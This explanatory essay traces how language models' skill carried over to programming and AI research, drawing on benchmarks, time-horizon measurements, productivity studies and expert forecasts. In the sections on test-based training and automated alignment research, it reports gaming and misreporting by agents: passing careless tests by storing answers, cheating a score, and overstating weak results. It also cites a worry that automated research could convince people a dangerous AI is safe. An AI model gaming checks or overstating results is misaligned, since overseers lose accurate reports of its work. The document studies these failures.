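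Part of the explanation may be that language models learn, whereas Deep Blue's engineers built in much of its chess knowledge by hand. Learning alone does not produce such broad ability, however. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game, and its skill did not extend to conversation or driving. The training material also matters, because a record of chess games contains only chess, while a large body of text contains history, arithmetic and computer code, and a model that learns about these makes better predictions.

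People also use language to set one another tasks. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasised in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that a model can learn a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. They gave a model the invented word "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and asked for examples. This ability extends a model's range from the tasks in its training to anything someone can describe, whereas Deep Blue could not be given a new task by describing it.

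Programs are also text, so a model that writes code can operate anything that code controls. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a model for computer work, but *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that within days an employee had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. To extend language models to other kinds of tasks, developers had to add images, tools and long practice on problems with checkable answers. Progress has been slowest on skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling laundry.

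### Whether the step was short

Bostrom wrote that a machine that understood language as well as an adult would either have general ability already or be "a very short step" from it. The dates in the table give a rough test of this claim. The table starts with GPT-3, the first model to write fluently on almost any subject.

| Ability | Example | Time after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | GPT-3, mid-2020 | – |
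| Short programs from a written description | OpenAI's Codex, mid-2021 | 1 year |
| Substantial changes to existing software | Coding agents, 2025 | About 5 years |
| Olympiad gold medal in mathematics | Google and OpenAI models, July 2025 | 5 years |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, autumn 2026 | Over 6 years |
| Some household and factory tasks in simulation | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Over 6 years |

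The six years since GPT-3 are a short time by the standards of AI, a field that was already 64 years old when the model appeared. Deep Blue has not led to anything similar in 29 years. Still, anyone who expected the rest to arrive almost at once has had a long wait, and engineers needed new training methods along the way.

The result also depends on when we say models reached adult-level understanding. GPT-3 was fluent but didn't understand language as well as an adult. A model from OpenAI's o1 family, which first appeared in late 2024, correctly answered all the comprehension questions that earlier models had got wrong. If models reached adult-level understanding then, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only about two years later. But by 2024 models could already write useful programs and solve hard mathematics problems, so they had part of the general ability before the starting date.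 A late starting date makes Bostrom's statement look better partly because other abilities have had more time to develop, so the test is fair only if we choose the date by looking at language alone.

Bostrom's statement also covers everything else that human intelligence can do, and robots cannot yet do all of it, though they are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot systems, ranks general language models first and second on its index, ahead of software designed for robots. On five robot-control tests, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. Playground projects that at the same pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year. If robots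 instead need another twenty years to do household work, Bostrom's "a very short step" will have been wrong for that part of human ability.

### Moving the goalposts and lowering them

Those who think language models confirmed the claim accuse critics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess is the usual example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a remark often attributed to John McCarthy that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI anymore. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that it is the supporters who changed the standard. They say artificial general intelligence originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and that supporters have reduced it to high test scores or economically useful work.

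Both charges have some merit. The designers of the Winograd challenge believed that passing it would take common sense, and later decided they had been wrong. They had reasons, but this still changed the standard. As for the other charge, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both announced in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence had arrived, without naming a definition or a test. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a subtler slip in the *Nature* commentary, from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and argues that the bigger problem is with the question itself.

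The safest way to judge the claim is by standards that people wrote down before the results came in, such as Bostrom's 2014 wording. His condition is adult-level understanding, which is more than fluency. He predicted that a system meeting it would do everything else that human intelligence can do, and a gold medal in mathematics falls short of that.

### Which reading fits which claim

If the claim is that fluency needs general intelligence, language models had refuted it by 2020. They also refuted the expectation that AI would master language last, since AI wrote fluent prose years before it produced new mathematics or competent robots.

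The claim that adult-level understanding needs general intelligence is still open. A clear counterexample would be a model that understood text as reliably as an adult but was poor at most other cognitive tasks. GPT-3 did not understand text well enough to qualify, and the later models that came close could also program and do mathematics. This pattern is only weak support for the claim, because we should also expect it if developers were simply improving many abilities at once.

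For people who use "understanding" to mean grounding or conscious experience, the natural conclusion is that language models bypassed the claim, at least if the models were trained only on text. Better proofs would give them no reason to change their minds. The criticism that the question is badly posed is stronger against claims that a machine has reached "human level" overall than against claims about a specific ability, such as following written instructions as reliably as an adult.

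Language models come closest to confirming Timothy Chow's engineering version of the claim, in which the method carries over to other problems even if the finished machine does not. Large neural networks trained first on text have become the basis for systems that write software, prove theorems and control robots. Developers have added a good deal to the original method, but no earlier success in AI has carried over to so many other tasks.

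## From language to programming

Programming is the clearest case of a language model's skill carrying over to other work. Yampolskiy had classed it as at least as hard as any AI-complete problem, because a programmer has to turn an ordinary description into code that meets every requirement, including unstated ones. By 2021 a language model could write short programs from a description, but the best models of late 2026 still often miss the unstated requirements.

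### Code as text

A program is text, so a model can learn to predict its next token as it does with prose. Abram Hindle and colleagues argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) that this should work well because programmers write for one another as well as for the computer, and repeat themselves a great deal. The researchers trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on existing code. They then added one to a code editor, where it saved programmers up to 61% more keystrokes than the editor's own suggestions, according to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021).

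Code is more repetitive than prose. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that Java's entropy under n-gram models is 3 to 4 bits lower than that of English. Each bit is a factor of two, so the next token is 8 to 16 times as predictable. Strict grammar is only part of the reason, since *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found Java more repetitive even after allowing for grammar. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) notes that programmers also prefer conventional code because it is easier to understand and maintain.

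A model that learns what code usually looks like also learns a little about bugs. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports that language models give lower probabilities to buggy code. But early neural networks learned the form of code well before its meaning, as they did with prose. Around 2015 Andrej Karpathy trained one that wrote C code with matching brackets and very few syntax errors, but it used variables it had never defined.

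Public code also contains comments, such as "return the largest even number in the list", which a programmer may write above a few lines of code. From millions of such pairs, a model learns which code goes with which description, much as it learns from bilingual texts which French sentence goes with which English one. A user can then specify a program in plain language by writing only the comment, because a likely continuation is code that does what the comment describes.

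### Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained GPT models further on public Python code and called the result Codex. They also wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description in English. The model writes the rest, and software runs the result on several test inputs. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, so fluency in prose was not enough. The largest Codex, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% on the first attempt.

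A model that draws tokens at random writes a different program each time, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts passes. They called this pass@k. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and in 21 of them both programs fail, so the result is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. For k = 5 it is 92%. The benchmark score is the average of these results over all problems for a given k.

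*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists Codex's scores as 28.8% for one attempt, 46.8% for ten and 72.3% for a hundred. If Codex had had the same 28.8% chance on every problem, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. The actual 46.8% means that Codex usually succeeded on some problems and almost always failed on others. The score for a hundred attempts shows that it could write a correct program for many problems on which it usually failed, although a user without tests would not know which of the hundred programs to keep.

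### Training with tests as the reward

Developers later used tests to train models as well as to score them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A typical version works like this:

1. The model receives a programming task and writes several solutions, say eight.
2. Software runs the tests and gives each solution 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
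3. An algorithm compares each solution with the average of the eight. If two pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing solutions score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so.

The model doesn't need to be shown a correct program, so it can learn solutions that no programmer has written down. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method depends on earlier training on text. OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which gives about 10²⁵⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens. An untrained network guessing among them would almost never write a program that passed the tests. A model that has learned to predict code already puts much of its probability on plausible programs, and the tests can then separate the correct ones from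 the rest.

The method depends on the quality of the tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) makes this point about benchmarks, but it matters more in training, where a model can learn to pass a careless test without doing the task. For instance, a program asked to sort lists could store the answers to the three lists in the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and notes that developers find this technique harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

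### Agents

A coding agent works in a loop, rather than writing a function and stopping as Codex did. Software around the model, often called a scaffold, lets it open and edit files and run commands, then adds the output to the text the model reads next. To fix a crash, an agent may search the project for the error message, read the relevant files, change a line, run the tests, find that another part has broken, and try again.

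Correcting mistakes in this way matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes the job only 12% of the time. If tests reveal every mistake and the agent can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and the agent finishes the job 82% of the time.

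An agent needs language skill at the beginning, to work out what the user wants, and whenever it reads documentation, comments or error messages. In between, it relies mostly on feedback. A test can show that the program gives the wrong total, but not that the user wanted the total in euros, unless someone wrote a test for that.

### Does training on prose help with code, and code with reasoning?

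Chen and colleagues compared Codex models that started from GPT models with others trained on code from the beginning. To their surprise, starting from a GPT model made training faster but did not improve the final result, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. This suggests that broad training on prose added little to the ability to write short functions. It does not show that a model can learn to program from requests without knowing any English, since public code is full of English comments and names. Agents that must read a long discussion before changing anything probably gain more from training on prose.

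The evidence for transfer from code to reasoning is stronger but mixed. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code to a model's early training raised its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, compared with training on text alone. In the same year, Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen varied the share of code in training and found that more code helped with mathematics and tasks requiring structured output, but could hurt on tests of grammar and knowledge of the world. Code seems to give models useful practice at following exact rules over several steps. But gains of this size cannot explain most of the progress in reasoning since 2024, which came more from practice on problems with checkable answers.

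### How good the agents are

From 2024 the usual test of agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent received the project and a description of the problem, and its changes had to pass the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the set, said the benchmark no longer measured progress. The projects and their fixes were public, so models had seen some of the problems during training. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentioned. A model could therefore score higher by remembering more, without being any better at programming.

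*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the problems and grading criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria test thoroughness, for instance whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place notices the same bug in similar code nearby.

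The descriptions leave much unsaid, as a colleague's would, so the benchmark comes close to Yampolskiy's definition of programming. On the previous version, eight leading models scored between 44% and 55%. On the new one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, but the other six scored between 18% and 29%. These scores are weighted, so 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. According to Cognition, models are now very good at following detailed specifications but struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of a change.

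METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, length means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent works. Researchers fit a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

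In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an earlier guess that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one in five chance of exceeding 40. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the test set had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. METR added much longer tasks for its latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

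The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios between horizons may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

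METR's experts also lack the background an employee would have for each task, and most of the tasks are self-contained and have results that software can check, while ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that models managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam tested extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to read "a work week" as a week of an employee's normal work.

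### Pull requests and releases

Studies of working programmers show how much of this ability turns into software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had issued an order in June 2025 to double output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the project. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

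He and colleagues attributed part of that increase, a rise of about 46%, to AI use. They compared developers before and after they started using AI with colleagues in the same months, though developers chose when and how much to use it. They found little sign that people had gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. In code repositories created before 2022, however, the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

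The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is encouraging but hard to interpret because code review had changed too. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated reviews covered 84%, up from 19%. Reviewers also approved more changes without comment.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

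| Measure | Level with all three tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code, combine it and decide when it is ready. In economic terms, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest model with that elasticity, where code A and human effort H count equally, output is:

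Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Better models can raise output beyond this limit only by taking over some of the human work, for instance by writing code that needs less review. Both studies use data from before the newest models, so they cannot show how far that has happened since.

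Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data could not distinguish between these explanations.

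## From programming to AI research

AI researchers, like other programmers, spend much of their time on work other than writing code. They have to decide which questions are worth investigating and judge whether an experiment has answered them. This other work limits how much faster coding can speed up their research.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team wants to stop a small language model from agreeing with users' false beliefs, a failure called sycophancy. The project might go like this:

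| Step | In this project | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | Find out what others have tried against sycophancy | Language |
| Choose a question | Decide whether new training data might help, and whether the answer would matter | Judgement |
| Design the experiment | Plan training runs that differ only in their data | Judgement, and language to describe the plan |
| Write the code | Turn the plan into training and testing programs | Code, and language to follow the plan |
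| Run it | Train the models and test them | Computing power |
| Interpret the result | Decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce | Judgement, and some code |
| Report | Write up the method and the findings | Language |

Teams repeat this loop many times, usually passing the result of each step to the next as text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, divides the work more coarsely into research and engineering. Its engineering category includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training.

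### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other step in AI research. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing that October, the company said Claude had made over 90% of code contributions in September. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic considered Claude's code "somewhat worse" than its employees' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

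Anthropic also published a broader measure in September. The company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The models may share Claude's blind spots, and the result depends on how they distinguish leading a task from carrying it out. But if the standard stayed the same, such a bias is more likely to distort the level than to produce so steep a rise.

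Asking employees is not obviously better. Anthropic surveyed its staff for a risk report in February 2026. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and its own earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. By August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

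### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than the researcher did in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time the following spring. However, BeInCrypto explains that the test used only moments just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Those choices are easier to beat, so the 64% does not show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. The improvement between models is more informative.

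Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a fairer comparison. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measured the last two. Their eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run works like this:

1. The model under test describes an experiment in English. It cannot run experiments itself.
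2. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the results.
3. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in all.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

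The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. For example, if the model took 40 GPU hours and the expert passed its final score after four, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, measured against the expert's result, have not sped up in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023. Models' speed at matching a good result has therefore improved much faster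 than their ability to surpass it.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods, so the lack of inventions does not set the models apart from people working under the same limits. The models were worse at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

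The tasks also had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had worked with the score available. Still, one would expect a drop if models depend on clear feedback.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents carry out most of the steps in the table. The agents worked on ten failures of alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), including sycophancy and deception, in open models with about two to seven billion weights. People chose the failures and the tests.

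For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could also read what the other agents had tried. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

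closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so neglecting any one test lowered the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40%, where an ordinary average would give 50%, and failing to improve on any one test gives zero.

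The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, working up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

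The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, so it includes some luck. It is better evidence that cheap, fast trial and error works than that the agents' ideas were good. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published approach. But starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results, so they did not seem to need human direction on these tasks.

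An earlier Anthropic study had a similar pattern. Agents looked for ways to train a stronger model using a weaker model's imperfect answers. Their score measured how much of the gap to training on correct answers they recovered. Two researchers recovered 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

In another test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, close to the 72% that the released Opus 4.8 scored after Anthropic's full alignment training.

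Agents that pursue a score can also try to cheat it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In most cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier result. The checks for side effects were also fairly loose and would have missed score drops of up to about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell after training for all ten failures.

### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

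*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests an earlier step, deciding which project is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. In each of the final test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

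Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance, but it probably did do worse than the researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

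Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, even though it was about as efficient as the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with a visible score. A model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can choose a better one, but in TASTE it has to choose without trying any of the experiments.

Agents that do get to run experiments still struggle when they have no score to work toward. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

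The agents had more trouble carrying out the research than coming up with ideas. They proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also used less than half of their budget for running the model. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so these failures were probably not specific to Claude.

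Other agents have chosen their own questions. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) took five papers from question to revised draft without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are weaker evidence than the rejections by experts.

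### Why judgement lags behind

The agents that worked on sycophancy got a score after about half an hour of training. A research proposal takes much longer to test. TASTE drew its topics from human-written projects that were meant to take four months. Even a finished project does not settle whether the proposal was good, because a sensible idea can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. Developers therefore cannot easily train judgement the way they train programming, by rewarding whatever passes a test.

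They could use expert opinion as the reward, but experts disagree. Before discussion, one researcher's preference in the TASTE study predicted another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17%, someone had misread the proposal. A reward based on such opinions would be very noisy. TASTE itself measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

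Training to follow instructions may even lower accuracy. Each proposal answered a written question, and the instructions told the models not to focus on how well it did so, but the models focused on that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

Poor judgement matters more when nobody can check the result. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

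### The bottleneck formula

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how slow steps limit the gain from fast ones. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s how many times faster it does that part:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 26 hours of that work ten times as fast. That part now takes 2.6 hours and the rest still takes 74, so the whole project takes 76.6 hours, which is 1.31 times as fast. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

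| Share automated (f) | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

By Anthropic's figure, Claude led 26% of the research and development done in August, but f is the share of time that this work took before AI. The 26% may include experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, and people also spend time supervising what Claude leads, so the real gain could be smaller than the formula gives for f = 0.26. But Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, for instance by writing the code, which could make the gain larger.

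Claude writes 90% of the code, but that share is not f either, because coding is only one of the steps. Anthropic's statement that its research was not yet twice as fast is more useful. If AI does its part ten times as fast, a speedup below 2 means f is below 0.56.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to how much code a company produces. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. For example, if the other work originally took half the time, output can at most double. A company that produces far more code than this must have sped up the other work too, or must be writing some code that it needs less. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with this analysis.

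Computing power is a separate bottleneck, because a training run takes just as long however quickly an agent wrote the code. Choosing experiments better reduces the time spent running them. If experiments take 40 of a project's 100 hours, choosing them 2.3 times as efficiently cuts that time to about 17 hours.

Estimates differ on how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as making researchers about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough. If f is the share of progress that waits for researchers rather than computers, doubling the pace requires an f of 0.63 if researchers become five times as fast, and 0.51 if they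 become 40 times as fast. A modest disagreement about f can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about how much faster researchers would have to be.

### How far language opened the way

In TasteVal, the model under test directs research almost entirely through language. It reads instructions and reports, and describes experiments in English for another system to carry out. A model that could not understand what it read or explain which experiments to run could not take part, so the objection to self-improving AI is right that AI research needs natural language.

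But fluency was far from enough. GPT-4 wrote fluent English in 2023 and had the same capable coding agent in TasteVal as every other model, but its multiplier was only 0.03. This means the best experts typically needed a little over one of their 40 GPU hours to match its final result. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason at length, reached only 0.07. Opus 5.5 exceeded the experts about three years after GPT-4. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test what closed the gap, but long training on tasks with checkable results, including work as coding agents, is a likely cause.

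Language also let developers build on what models had already learned. An agent trained on text about sycophancy can start with a published method instead of a random one, and the same model can write the code to test it. Further progress has depended on computing power and on results that software can score. Choosing a research question takes little code or computing power, and the question can be stated in a few sentences, but models have improved at this much less than at the experiments that follow.

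## What experts forecast for language tasks and when they were met

In a large 2016 survey, machine learning researchers expected AI to transcribe speech, translate and answer questions within a decade, but to take more than 40 years to prove publishable theorems. Their forecasts for language were roughly right, while their forecast for mathematics was decades too long. Some people who called language AI-complete had expected machines to master it last.

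### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those invited took part. The survey covered 32 tasks, from playing Angry Birds to proving theorems. Each researcher saw four, chosen at random, so the forecast for each task comes from a few dozen people.

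The researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task could therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrated it, or even if no one ever did.

Half the researchers named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is when the average curve reaches 50%. For example, if three researchers put the chance that a task will be feasible within ten years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the median forecast is ten years.

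The two ways of asking often gave different results, though they should have agreed. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers who named years gave AI an even chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 27.5%. Levermore (2023), who later scored the forecasts, found that across ten tasks, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

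Wording mattered even more for the long-range questions. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median forecast for it was 45 years. Other researchers first considered several specific jobs, then estimated when machines could do every occupation. Their median was 122 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. Because the two forecasts contradict each other by so much, neither deserves much weight.

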